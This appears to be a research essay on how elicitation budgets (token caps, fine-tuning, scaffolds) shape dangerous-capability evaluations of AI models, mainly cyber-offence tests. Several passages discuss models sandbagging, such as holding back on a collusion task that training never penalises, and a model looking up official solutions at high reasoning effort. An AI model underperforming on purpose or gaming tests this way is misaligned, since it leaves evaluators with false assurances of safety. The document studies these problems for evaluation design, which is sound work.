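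*Show Your Work* also explains that a comparison with unequal budgets is conclusive only when the method with the smaller budget wins, because giving that method more would not change the result. If the method with the larger budget wins, the reason might be the method or the budget.

This suggests that a developer who wants to show that a new model is no more dangerous than an old one should deliberately give the new one a larger elicitation budget. Suppose that B in the invented example is already on sale and A is new. With 10 million tokens each, A looks slightly safer. With 30 million tokens for A and 10 million for B, A scores 28% and B scores 24%, so the results don't support the developer's claim.

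Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues doubted that any simple way to make a comparison fair existed. An equal number of trials favours a method whose good settings are already well known, and nobody can measure how much past experience went into that knowledge. The same is true of scaffolds that evaluators have refined for years on a developer's earlier models.

Their estimate of the expected best score is too low on average, as Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*. In one simulated case with 25 trials, this bias put two methods in the wrong order. The 95% confidence intervals for the expected best of 20 trials, estimated from a sample of 50, contained the true value only about 70% of the time. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021) then compared three estimators in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* and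 found that the two biased ones led to the fewest wrong conclusions about which model was better.

Both findings can be right. Estimates that are too low for both methods are acceptable to someone choosing between them, but not to an evaluator checking that a model stays below a danger threshold.

AlgoPerf, a competition for training methods, has some of the most detailed budget rules. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms*, Dahl, Schneider and colleagues (2023) say that directly comparing two training curves that cross is "ill-posed". They instead measure how long each method takes to reach a fixed target score. They also treat the tuning procedure as part of the method, much as *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning* (2019) counts the effort of finding good settings as part of a method's performance.

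*Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) describes the rules of the first competition. In one track, the organisers tried five settings, kept the fastest, repeated the procedure five times and scored the median. In the other, methods had to tune themselves and got three times as much running time. The winner of that track did not need the extra time on any task it completed. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) reports that by the next round the organisers had cut the allowance to one and a half times the first track's running time. Fixed budgets can evidently be revised and stay in use, which is relevant to Anthropic's complaint that specific numbers go out of date.

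The 2026 round also produced a real case of crossing curves. A method called DiLoCo did best when researchers could try five settings or fewer, because only 1% of its settings failed badly. Two other methods failed on about 70% of theirs but did better than DiLoCo at larger budgets.

Measuring the effort needed to reach a target would suit safety tests well. In the invented example, A reaches the 30% threshold at about 46 million tokens and B at about 316 million. Those figures are more useful than two scores at 10 million tokens, because evaluators can compare them with what an attacker could afford. AlgoPerf records an infinite time for a method that misses its target within the limit, which is reasonable in a contest. A safety test should instead record "more than 10 million" for a model that has not reached the target by 10 million tokens.

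The analogy with machine learning fails on the question of who sets the budget. Researchers compare training methods so that someone can choose one, and that person also decides how much to spend on tuning it. A safety test tries to bound the harm from an attacker, who decides how much to spend. A median of five repeats reflects reliable performance, but an attacker may need to succeed only once. The incentives also differ, because poor elicitation helps a developer pass a safety test, whereas competitors in machine learning have a reason to tune well. The machine-learning work supports publishing whole capability curves, but it doesn't support calling a model safe based on one point.

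### From a failed test to a claim of safety

Evaluators rarely explain how they get from "the model failed within our budget" to "the model cannot do serious harm". Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) do so for cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. Safety cases, which are used in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. The template sets out an inability argument, which is meant to show that a model is too weak to be dangerous even without safeguards.

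The argument starts by dividing attacks into conventional and novel ones. Developers can't write tests for novel attacks, which nobody has thought of yet, so they have to watch for them after release. For conventional attacks, they list risk models, each combining an attacker, a method and a target, and test at least the easiest. In the worked example, a technical non-expert uses the model to find and exploit software flaws in critical national infrastructure. The proxy tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player retrieves a string of characters hidden in a computer system. The model passes the safety test if it cannot raise the non-expert to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", the next tier of attacker.

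Put as an inference from a failed test, the argument needs five premises:

1. The model scored below the threshold when evaluators spent budget b.
2. No relevant attacker could get it over the threshold with more or better effort.
3. A model that fails the proxy tasks cannot give that attacker dangerous help in the real world.
4. The list of attackers, methods and targets includes all those that matter.
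5. The first four premises stay true for as long as the model is in use.

The budget matters mainly for the second premise. A larger budget makes that premise more believable, but giving another model the same budget does not, because the premise is about one model and its attackers.

Goemans and colleagues therefore treat the claim that a model was not under-elicited as a separate claim that needs its own evidence. How much effort is needed depends on the attacker. Limited elicitation may be enough for unsophisticated attackers, but the most capable ones require state-of-the-art elicitation. In that case, evaluators continue, much as in METR's guidelines, until spurious failures have disappeared and further work brings diminishing returns. Ideally, they stop only when they know of no approach that would predictably produce a large improvement. They should also document the process and submit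 the transcripts to independent review.

The template includes objections to its own claims. A state might fine-tune the model on a private database of software flaws that evaluators have never seen, and people who discover better techniques may keep them secret. The proposed remedy for both is a conservative threshold, which serves the same purpose as METR's safety margin.

A conservative threshold helps only if the margin is larger than the elicitation gap. In the invented example, lowering the threshold from 30% to 20% would flag A at 10 million tokens, but it would also flag B, even though B needs more than 300 million tokens to reach 30%. A single margin for all models is too small for those whose scores rise sharply with effort or too large for those whose scores don't.

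The template treats each claim as simply true or false, and Goemans and colleagues suggest that later versions assign probabilities. Suppose the first premise is certain and each of the other four has a 90% chance of holding if the earlier ones do. The whole argument then holds with a probability of 66%. Perfect elicitation would raise that to only 73%. (The model might still be harmless if the argument fails, but the test would not have shown it.)

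### Human attackers and unexpected inputs

The second premise is about what people could do with a model. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* distinguishes this from what the model might do by itself. Human-bounding elicitation puts an upper limit on what a human adversary could achieve by modifying the model or interacting with it. Generalization-bounding elicitation puts an upper limit on what the model might do if something it encounters in deployment "unlocks" dangerous behaviour that never appeared in testing.

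An evaluator can estimate what real attackers could extract from a model by having a red team, a group of testers who play the attacker, stand in for them. Redwood Research gives the example of 100 full-time contractors standing in for lone-wolf terrorists. The contractors probably outnumber the terrorists and are probably more skilled, so if they fail to extract a capability, the terrorists would probably fail too. An elicitation budget is well suited to this kind of comparison of labour and skill.

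The comparison holds only while conditions stay the same. No red team can do the work of everyone who might improve a published model over the following years. A developer who keeps the model on its own servers can rerun the tests as techniques improve, so a sensible budget would include repeated tests as well as one large effort before release.

With generalization-bounding elicitation, evaluators have to argue that their methods remove whatever makes the model underperform, because they have no opponent to outspend. For fine-tuning, they have to show that the model also underperforms on the training tasks, that training penalises it for doing so, and that the penalty changes its behaviour on the final test. A larger budget may not help them show any of these.

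Redwood Research illustrates the problem with a developer who randomly splits ten dangerous tasks into five for training and five for testing. Suppose the model holds back on only one task, which involves colluding with other AI systems, and that task is assigned to the test set. Training never penalises the model for holding back, so the developer wrongly concludes that it cannot collude. Doubling the effort spent on the five training tasks would not correct this error.

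Some training could lower an agent's score. AI agents on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts. Training such an agent to imitate the experts might make it give up a strategy that suits it better. A capability curve may not rise with every extra hour of work, so evaluators should keep the best version they find instead of the last one.

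According to *Declare and Justify*, when a model acts on its own, evaluators have to get close to the "true limit" of its abilities, and it is unclear how they could justify claiming to have done so. "Equal threat actor" is little help here, because the model is the threat actor. A more natural starting point for the run-time budget is the computing power the model will have in deployment, which may be far more than any test allows.

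### One budget for a thousand capabilities

Whether the 1% of training cost in Anthropic's first policy is enough depends on how many dangerous capabilities it has to cover. For a model that cost $100 million to train, it comes to $1 million, which would pay for a lot of work on one capability. If a thousand capabilities each need separate work, it comes to $1,000 apiece, less than METR's minimum of $1,600 for one attempt at an eight-hour task.

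An attacker can spend the whole $1 million on the one capability that matters to them. To match that attacker on each of a thousand capabilities, the developer might have to spend $1 billion, ten times what it cost to train the model.

One defence of the 1% is that capabilities share many of the same obstacles. Removing the model's refusals or fixing a bug in its scaffold helps evaluators test both hacking and biology. If $900,000 of the budget goes on shared work, every capability benefits, so it matters much less that only $100 remains for each. This argument is strongest for general failures of effort and weak for skills that depend on specialist data, since a dataset of software flaws does little to bring out knowledge of virology.

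A developer could also choose ten of the thousand at random, spend $100,000 on each and generalise from the results. But if elicitation worked on all ten, the developer could be 95% confident only that it would work on at least 740 of the thousand. Random sampling helps even less against selective sandbagging. If a model held back on 20 of the thousand, a random sample of ten would miss all 20 about 82% of the time.

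A thousand is probably too many, since company policies name only a handful of dangerous domains. With ten domains, each would get $100,000. One per cent therefore looks adequate for a few broad capabilities with shared obstacles, but not for a long list of capabilities that each need their own data and expertise. If the money is concentrated on a few capabilities, however, heavy fine-tuning may teach the model a skill instead of eliciting it, which would mislead evaluators who want to know what the model might do by itself.

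### When the test itself is too small

Evaluators with too little money may also leave out tasks. Bova (2025), in *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation*, simulated how this would delay the discovery that a model had become dangerous. In the simulation, the cost of running a task is proportional to the time a person would need for it. A full evaluation covers tasks that the model completes between 10% and 90% of the time. When money is short, evaluators drop the hardest tasks first.

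Bova simulated testing new models every three months from 2025 to 2030, assuming that the length of task they could complete doubled about every seven months. The danger threshold was a time horizon of 2^20 seconds, or about 12 days. One scoring method added up success rates with more weight on harder tasks, much as many current evaluations implicitly do. It detected the threshold crossing on time only with close to a full budget. With less, it detected the crossing late, and as the budget shrank it missed the crossing entirely in a growing share of runs. The other method fitted a curve relating success to task length, as METR does for its time horizons, and still detected the crossing on time after large budget cuts.

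The second method still works on a smaller budget partly because of how costs grow with difficulty. If each step in difficulty doubles the cost, the hardest step in a wide range of tasks accounts for about half the total. Halving the budget therefore removes only about one step, and the remaining tasks still determine most of the curve. However, the weighted score loses the tasks that would have added most to it.

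The second method also has an advantage in the simulation that it might not have elsewhere. Bova generated the models' successes from the same kind of curve that the method fits and gave every model the same slope, although the slopes in the underlying data varied a good deal. Extrapolating from easy tasks to hard ones was therefore bound to work fairly well.

Bova varied the money available for tasks and left the effect of elicitation effort to later work. Fitting a curve to the results would not correct for poor elicitation, because weak scaffolding can lower the results on every task. If weak scaffolding halved each model's measured time horizon, evaluators with a full set of tasks would still detect the danger one doubling late, which is seven months at the pace Bova assumed.

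## Experiments that vary the computing power used on a task

Run-time compute is the easiest part of an elicitation budget to study, because evaluators can give one model the same tasks and change only the limit. AISI did this in March 2026 with Irregular, a security company that tests AI models. Each team used some of its own private cyber tasks. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed up to 1,000 turns. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so AISI's scaffold compressed the earlier parts of long attempts to let the model continue. Irregular's scaffold did something similar.

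The teams compared models released in November 2025 with older ones. Both the newer and older models solved more tasks with more compute, but the newer models gained more from the largest budgets. They could productively use 10 to 50 times the tokens that evaluators typically allowed. Low token limits had made more sense for earlier models, which tended to lose track of their work or fail to recover from mistakes, so extra tokens mostly raised the cost.

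Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the limit adds a similar number of percentage points to the success rate, so each further gain of that size takes twice as many additional tokens as the last. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million. That is a little over five points per doubling, so gaining another five points would require a limit of about 100 million tokens.

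AISI acknowledges that its samples were large enough to show this trend but too small to estimate the success rates precisely. It also couldn't determine exactly how much of the gain came from the models and how much from the scaffold. An evaluator who raised the limit to 50 million tokens without a way to compress the record might see much less improvement.

### Cost per success

Even with a success rate of 1%, an attacker who pays $1 per attempt can expect to succeed after spending about $100. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* therefore proposes reporting the expected cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. In one of its challenges, a model exploited a misused encryption scheme in 1.7% of attempts, at $3.81 each, so a success cost $224. In another, the model had to exploit a known flaw and spread through a network. It succeeded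 in about 4% of attempts at $40.18 each, or $965 per success.

This figure depends on when evaluators cut an attempt off. If the limit is very low, almost no attempt succeeds and each success is expensive. A higher limit brings more successes and the cost falls. Eventually it rises again, because most of the attempts still running have gone wrong somewhere and are unlikely to recover. An invented example shows the dip:

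| Token limit | Average cost per attempt | Success rate | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | $2 | 2% | $100 |
| 30 million | $5 | 10% | $50 |
| 50 million | $8 | 13% | $62 |

Raising the limit from 30 million to 50 million costs $3 more per attempt and raises the success rate by three percentage points, or $100 for each extra success. Starting a new attempt with a limit of 30 million costs only $50 per success. AISI and Irregular suggest choosing a budget at the lowest point on the cost-per-success curve to avoid overspending.

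The lowest point is a good estimate of where an attacker who can retry freely would stop, but I doubt it is a good place to end a safety test. In the example, stopping at 30 million tokens would lower the reported success rate from 13% to 10%, and a task that the model first solves at 40 million would count as unsolved. Evaluators also have to test past the lowest point to find it. Because it varies with the model and the tasks, it doesn't provide a matched budget.

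Irregular limits the cost-per-success metric to attackers whose main obstacle is money. A state-backed group breaking into a closely watched system may get only one or two attempts before the defenders notice, so its chance of success per attempt matters more than the price. Prices also fall over time, which is a reason to report tokens as well as dollars. If a model never succeeds, the cost per success is undefined, so Irregular asks evaluators to state how much they spent before giving up. Failure after $10,000 is much stronger evidence that the model can't do the task than failure after $2.

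### The cost of a whole suite

The version of AISI's cyber suite that McFadyen and colleagues analysed has 71 tasks with five attempts at each, or 355 attempts in total. At AISI's average of $10 per attempt, a full evaluation would cost about $3,550 per model, or $35,500 for ten models. Even if every attempt cost $60, the most that any attempt cost in AISI's March study, evaluating one model would cost $21,300. These estimates leave out staff, servers and any work on the scaffold.

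Five attempts per task are enough to estimate an average over 71 tasks, but too few to estimate the success rate on any one task precisely. If a model fails a task five times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1.5% takes 200 failures in a row. Running 200 attempts at all 71 tasks would cost about $142,000 per model. Evaluators could save money by repeating only the tasks that the model never solved. If there were 20 such tasks, 195 more attempts at each would cost $39,000 at the average price, and probably more, since failed attempts often run until they reach the computing limit.

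### Capability curves in other domains

A few months later, AISI published a study that covered software engineering, mathematics, academic questions and healthcare as well as hacking. It recommends reporting a capability curve, which plots a model's score against the effort spent, instead of a score at one budget.

McFadyen and colleagues tested three successive models from Anthropic and three from OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five public benchmarks. Each model made ten attempts at every task and could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In half of the attempts, the software showed the model whether each answer was correct. The table shows the models' average gain when the budget rose from the top of the usual range to the study's limit.

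| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget tested (tokens) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
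| HealthBench | Medical advice | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, and the gains on the top two benchmarks varied widely from model to model.

AISI's summary reports a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks, which seems to contradict the table. The figures differ because the summary uses a different starting point, measuring the gain from 1 million tokens to 10 million. TerminalBench's time limits vary from task to task, so its usual budgets run from roughly 1 million to 7.3 million tokens. Usual budgets therefore appear to hide a lot of ability if the gain is measured from the bottom of that range, and very little if it is measured from the top. A full curve shows the gain from either starting point.

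The curves also give a model credit from the moment it submits a correct answer, even if it later changes that answer. This scoring suits hacking, but it overstates the model's ability when nobody can tell which of its answers is right. On Humanity's Last Exam, models gained 15.5 points from the larger budget when they were told whether each answer was correct, and 8.3 points when they weren't.

Newer models improved mainly by solving tasks that earlier ones could not, and by solving them more consistently. They used significantly fewer tokens per solution on only four of the six benchmarks in this analysis, which included AISI's cyber suite. The same low token cap therefore hides more of a newer model's ability than of an older one's.

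### Why a uniform cap cuts off the longest tasks first

AISI took 78 of its cyber tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks and plotted the fewest tokens any model had needed for each against the time a skilled person would take. The number of tokens grew roughly in proportion to human time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0. AISI's rule of thumb is that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week's work billions. This implies faster growth than the formula, under which a 40-hour week's work should take at most 40 times as many tokens as an hour-long task.

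Other researchers have found different rates. *Think Fast* (2026), which estimates how long a task models can do without reasoning step by step, reports that models used about 15 times as many reasoning tokens on tasks that take humans ten times as long. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) reports that the tokens used per correct answer on a set of mathematical programming puzzles grew more slowly than human time. In all three studies, longer tasks needed more tokens, so a uniform cap would restrict them more than shorter tasks at any of these rates.

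Suppose a model needs 1.5 million tokens for every hour that a person would need. It would then hit a cap of 2.5 million tokens on any task that takes a person more than 1 hour 40 minutes, and a cap of 10 million on any task over 6 hours 40 minutes. Under either cap, it can finish the short tasks and check its work, but it can't finish the long ones, whatever its ability. In Bova's simulation, evaluators saved money by leaving out the hardest tasks, and fitting a curve to the rest largely made up for the omission. A uniform cap is worse in this respect because the long tasks stay in the data as failures and distort the curve.

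AISI measured how the token budget affects a model's time horizon, defined as the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. One recent model's horizon on cyber tasks rose from around 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to around 4 hours with 50 million. For the most capable models, it rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. A 20-fold increase in budget therefore lengthened the horizon sixfold or sevenfold. AISI's formula implies that the horizon would have grown at least 20-fold if tokens had been the only obstacle, so the models must also have failed some of the longer tasks for other reasons. The Project Euler researchers similarly concluded that the models' main limitation on their puzzles was reliability.

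The cap also affects how fast AI capabilities appear to be improving. Among models released over the previous year, the trend in the best horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If horizons seemed to double every four months at the smaller budget, they would double every two and a half months at the larger one. A government that scheduled its safeguards using the slower trend would have them ready too late.

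Errors in the human times seem to matter less for this purpose. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were consistently too high or too low. Token limits based on each task's human time could therefore be off by about a factor of two.

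That problem grows with the length of the tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite. For tasks like these, evaluators increasingly have to guess the human time too, and they would need larger token limits. At 1.5 million tokens per human hour, a 40-hour task would take 60 million tokens, more than AISI allowed per attempt in its March study.

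### The Last Ones

The rate of 1.5 million tokens per hour comes from The Last Ones, AISI's 20-hour simulated cyberattack, which models needed at least 30 million tokens to complete. The agent has to break in, steal credentials, move from one machine to another and copy protected data out of an internal database. AISI divides the attack into 32 steps, so a model gets credit for partial progress.

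In AISI's tests of April 2026, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16. AISI did not put the same effort into every model. It gave three models about ten attempts at the full budget and four others about five. It stopped the two oldest, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o, at 10 million tokens. That was probably a sensible way to save money, but AISI's chart therefore doesn't show what the oldest models could do with 100 million.

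By May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the whole attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished it in 3 of 10. Both models can therefore carry out the attack, but there were too few attempts to establish which is better. The true success rates could be anywhere from about 26% to 88% for Mythos Preview and from 7% to 65% for GPT-5.5. The newer Mythos Preview also finished a second simulated attack, "Cooling Tower", which no model had completed before. AISI points out that a developer can noticeably change a model's abilities without releasing it under a new name, and an evaluator who used the whole budget on the first version would miss such a change.

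METR's 2024 protocol would allow far more compute for The Last Ones than AISI's cap does. At $100 an hour, 20 hours of expert labour cost $2,000, and METR's minimum would be twice that, or $4,000 per attempt. Even at $60 for 50 million tokens, $4,000 would buy more than 3 billion tokens, over 30 times AISI's cap. Whether the extra tokens would help is unknown. However, AISI notes that on MirrorCode, which tests whether models can rebuild existing software from scratch, a recent model used up to 1 billion tokens to make progress that earlier models could not.

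### Where more compute helped less

HealthBench is the clearest exception to the rising curves. All six models that McFadyen and colleagues tested on it levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. According to AISI, extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code or trying an exploit. A model giving medical advice gets no such feedback. This suggests that a budget chosen for hacking is a poor fit for tests of biological knowledge, where very long attempts may help little. However, HealthBench tests advice to patients and clinicians and doesn't directly measure knowledge of pathogens.

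A flat curve also does not rule out that some other kind of extra compute would help. When McFadyen and colleagues split the HealthBench budget across ten separate attempts and kept the best, the average rose from 0.50 to 0.78. They scored this as the share of conversations with at least one answer above a set standard, so the gain depends on having someone who can recognise the best answer. On FrontierMath, three of the newer models did slightly worse when the same budget went to ten attempts instead of one.

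METR's evidence on software tasks is mixed. In its March study, AISI cautioned that METR's results suggested scores might not keep rising at high budgets on all software engineering tasks. However, joelbkr recalls in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* that METR's staff expected scores on RE-Bench, its set of AI research tasks, to level off, but the best result kept improving as the number of attempts grew. A single attempt typically does plateau, but agents on RE-Bench can see their scores as they work, so a scaffold can start again and keep the best result. METR's staff don't yet know which kinds of task stop benefiting from more tokens.

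AISI also found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the suite. It had not yet published the detailed analysis behind this figure. Some of these reversals may be due to chance over a handful of attempts, but they are common enough that evaluators shouldn't assume a new model can do everything the old one could. A short test might include only tasks on which the new model is weaker.

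### Budgets that agents leave unused

An agent given 50 million tokens may not use them all. On PostTrainBench, where agents have ten hours to improve a small language model by training it, several models from Anthropic and OpenAI stopped after two to four hours on average. joelbkr thinks they were probably under-elicited, since longer runs tended to score higher. That correlation is only suggestive, because better agents may find more to do and so run longer.

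In their own tests, McFadyen and colleagues ended an attempt once the model had given essentially the same answer three times in a row. On SWE-Bench Pro, 92% of the attempts without feedback ended this way. Only 8% used the full 30 million tokens, compared with 0.3% of the attempts with feedback. SWE-Bench Pro scores therefore rose little at the top of the token range partly because so few attempts got that far. On TerminalBench, where about a third of the attempts without feedback ran out of tokens, all six models were still improving at the limit.

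Agents may also use a smaller share of a larger allowance. In one experiment, agents had to learn an unseen judge's taste in poems from a limited supply of the judge's scores. Agents with a larger supply used more scores but a smaller proportion of them. When agents were told to keep working, they still declared in 13 of 15 runs that they had run out of improvements, and the runs ended on average with more than half of the scores unused. When the software refused to let them finish until they had used 95% of their allowance, they scored old attempts again in large batches to use it up.

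An evaluator who reports only the token cap overstates the effort when agents stop early, and one who imposes a minimum may get wasted tokens. Reporting the tokens actually used and the reason each attempt ended would reveal both problems. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) set a target of 100 million tokens per task and resumed the same session whenever an agent quit early. This brings token use much closer to the budget, but it can't ensure that the agent uses the additional tokens well.

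Tokens vary in cost. At every step, an agent rereads much of what came before, and providers charge less for text they have recently processed and stored. *When Agents Slow Down* counts these cached tokens in full, while *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) counts them at a tenth of the rate for ordinary input and counts newly written text at twice that rate. Under the second method, a budget that covers 1 million newly written tokens would cover 20 million cached tokens. Two caps of 5 million tokens may therefore represent very different amounts of work unless the evaluators count tokens the same way.

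### Reasoning-effort settings

Many models now have a reasoning effort setting, with levels such as "low", "high" and "max", that controls how much they think before answering. Each developer defines its own levels, so the same label does not necessarily mean equal effort across models. One model tested in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) had no reasoning level below "high". McFadyen and colleagues ran Anthropic's models at "xhigh" and OpenAI's at "high", with the same limit on reasoning tokens per step.

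Sun and colleagues tested eight models on two sets of exam-style questions and two sets of agent tasks. The models usually solved more tasks at higher effort settings. But OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 of 89 command-line tasks at "high" and 73 at "xhigh", solving five new ones but failing eight that it had solved at "high". Sun and colleagues ran each of these tasks only once per setting, and in a separate test with repeated runs, such reversals were about as common as chance would produce. The drop is weak evidence that "xhigh" is worse, but the eight failures show that a single run at the highest setting can miss tasks the model can solve.

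The cost was more predictable. On tasks that a model solved at every setting, the most expensive setting cost up to 42 times as much as the cheapest. Turning reasoning off didn't reliably save money. GPT-5.6 Luna, a related model, cost 4.6 times as much with no reasoning as it did at "low", because it took about four times as many steps to finish.

Higher effort can also change how a model gets its answers. On SWE-Bench Pro, the history of each task's files contained the official solution. GPT-5.6 Sol looked it up on 16% of tasks at "low" effort and 75% at "xhigh". After the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, its success rate at "xhigh" fell from 77% to 59%. In a dangerous capability evaluation, a score that rises with effort might likewise come from looking up answers. Evaluators should read transcripts from the highest-effort runs before they treat the rise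 as a gain in ability.

Sun and colleagues recommend starting each task at the lowest setting and moving up only after a check shows the model has failed. This matched or beat running every task at the highest setting, and it cost less for most of the commercial models. The method suits hacking tasks with automatic checks. Evaluators would find it harder to use for advice on biological weapons, where they may need an expert to judge each answer before deciding whether to try again.

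### Minimum informative budgets and cheaper forecasts

AISI has not yet published any of the "minimum informative budgets" it is working on, but McFadyen and colleagues used a simple measure of whether a curve has flattened. They took the gain from the last doubling of the budget and converted it to a rate per tenfold increase:

g = [score at the cap − score at half the cap] / log₁₀ 2

They describe growth as weak if g is below one percentage point, which means a gain of less than 0.3 points from the last doubling. By this measure, all ten models tested on AISI's cyber suite were still improving at 50 million tokens, so a minimum informative budget for those tasks would have to be higher.

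The measure is fragile when samples are small. With 355 attempts, one success changes the success rate by 0.28 percentage points. The curve counts as flat if only one attempt succeeds between 25 million and 50 million tokens, but as rising if two do. A rule that determines whether a safety test was adequate shouldn't depend on one attempt, so evaluators would need more repeats near the cap or an uncertainty range around g. They would also have to check that the curve flattened because the model had reached its limit and not because the agents had stopped working on the task.

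Evaluators could save a lot of money by estimating high-budget scores from cheaper runs. AISI is developing methods for this and has suggested extending the observed curve. If a model gains about five points each time the token budget doubles, up to 10 million tokens, an evaluator can extend the curve to 50 million and predict about 12 more points. The forecast works only if the pattern continues, and evaluators have seen curves flatten within the range they tested.

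The method is least reliable for a single long task. On The Last Ones, runs limited to 10 million tokens would have produced a flat line at zero, and therefore a forecast of zero. Counting the steps completed would have given an earlier sign of progress. Evaluators could also use the time a human needs for a task to estimate roughly how many tokens it requires, and avoid drawing conclusions from runs with far fewer.

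An agent that knows it has 10 million tokens may also plan differently from one that knows it has 50 million. If so, its run would differ from the first fifth of a 50-million-token run. Evaluators can check for this by running a few models at both budgets and comparing the forecasts with the results. They would need to repeat the check as models improve, since AISI found that newer models gain more from the same increase in compute. Even a rough forecast could help them decide which models to test at full budget, but they would still need full-budget runs for a model close to a danger threshold.

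## Experiments that vary fine-tuning and agent design

Evaluators can double a token limit by changing one number. Adaptation compute is harder to vary, because they can put the same amount into training, redesigning the scaffold or trying out prompts, and the result depends on which they choose. Experiments on adaptation also start from models in very different states, which helps explain why their estimates of how much it improves performance differ.

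### Eight GPU-hours, spent five ways

Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, fixed the total budget and varied how an attacker might spend it. They allowed 8 hours on an H100, a GPU used to train and run AI models, which cost under $36. They assumed the attacker had no help from experts, stronger models or outside data, so any improvement had to come from the model itself and from the test's signal that an attempt had succeeded.

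Wei and colleagues used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, an open model with 32 billion weights, in a scaffold designed for hacking exercises. The main test was InterCode CTF, a set of 100 capture-the-flag tasks from a competition for high-school students. They dropped ten tasks that the agent had no way to solve, mostly because servers had shut down. They split the rest into 54 development tasks, which the attacker could practise on, and 36 test tasks of similar difficulty.

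Without any improvement, the agent succeeded on 58% of single attempts at the test tasks. The best use of the 8 GPU-hours raised this to about 81%, a relative gain of more than 40%, or about 23 percentage points.

Three of the five ways of spending the budget use run-time compute. The attacker can repeat the task from the start, allow more rounds of action and feedback within one attempt, or have the model rewrite its instructions after each failure (prompt refinement). The other two use adaptation compute. In self-training, the attacker fine-tunes the model on its own successful attempts at the development tasks. In workflow refinement, the model redesigns the procedure the scaffold follows, and the attacker keeps the version that does best on the development tasks.

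| Way of spending | What 8 GPU-hours buys | Success on test tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated attempts | Up to 33 attempts | 81% after 10 attempts |
| More rounds per attempt | More than is useful: gains stop at 40 rounds, which take 2.5 GPU-hours | 58% with 30 rounds |
| Prompt refinement | Up to 15 attempts | 81% after 10 attempts |
| Self-training | One training run, then up to 3 attempts | 53% on one attempt |
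| Workflow refinement | Two or three redesigns | 63% on one attempt, after 2 redesigns |

These success rates come from the study's average counts of failed tasks. In most of those counts, the unimproved agent starts at 55% rather than 58%, a difference of about one task.

Wei and colleagues conclude that prompt refinement is the most dangerous of the five, because the model learns from its failures and searches more efficiently. Their results support this only weakly. Refinement left 8.0 tasks unsolved after five attempts and 6.7 after ten, compared with 8.9 and 7.0 for plain repetition. Refinement also costs more per attempt, so the same money buys about twice as many plain repetitions.

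The result for self-training is harder to interpret. The attacker collected 33 successful attempts and trained the model on them for five passes. Wei and colleagues report that the trained model consistently beat the original on the test tasks, but they also report that the average number of failures rose slightly, from 16.2 to 16.8. Training for ten passes made the model's answers less varied and doubled how often it got stuck repeating a single approach. These results give little evidence that self-training helped at this budget.

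Part of the improvement came from fixing what METR would call spurious failures. The unimproved agent failed about three tasks per run because it wrote commands in a format the scaffold could not read. Workflow refinement eliminated these errors, and total failures fell by three. Fixing the format by hand might have given an evaluator much of the same gain without using any of the budget.

Extra rounds helped little on harder tests. Tripling the limit from 10 to 30 rounds raised success from 5% to 6% on Cybench's 40 professional-level hacking tasks, and from 2.6% to 3.4% on 200 university-level tasks. In one InterCode attempt with a limit of 60 rounds, the agent repeated itself from round five until the rounds ran out. A gain of 40% on one fairly easy benchmark therefore does not reliably predict the gain from spending $36 on other benchmarks.

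### When the attacker gets only one try

Repeated attempts and prompt refinement both need a target that returns to its starting state after each failure, such as a program that attackers have copied to their own computer. Against a target that does not reset, such as a login page that locks the account after several wrong passwords, the attacker has to make all improvements beforehand or within a single attempt.

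This rules out the two best uses of the budget. Of the three that remain, workflow refinement did best, at 63%. The same $36 therefore bought about 26 percentage points against a target that resets and about 8 against one that doesn't. Wei and colleagues recommend assessing them separately. A single budget in GPU-hours would not show this difference, because the attacker spends the same amount in both cases.

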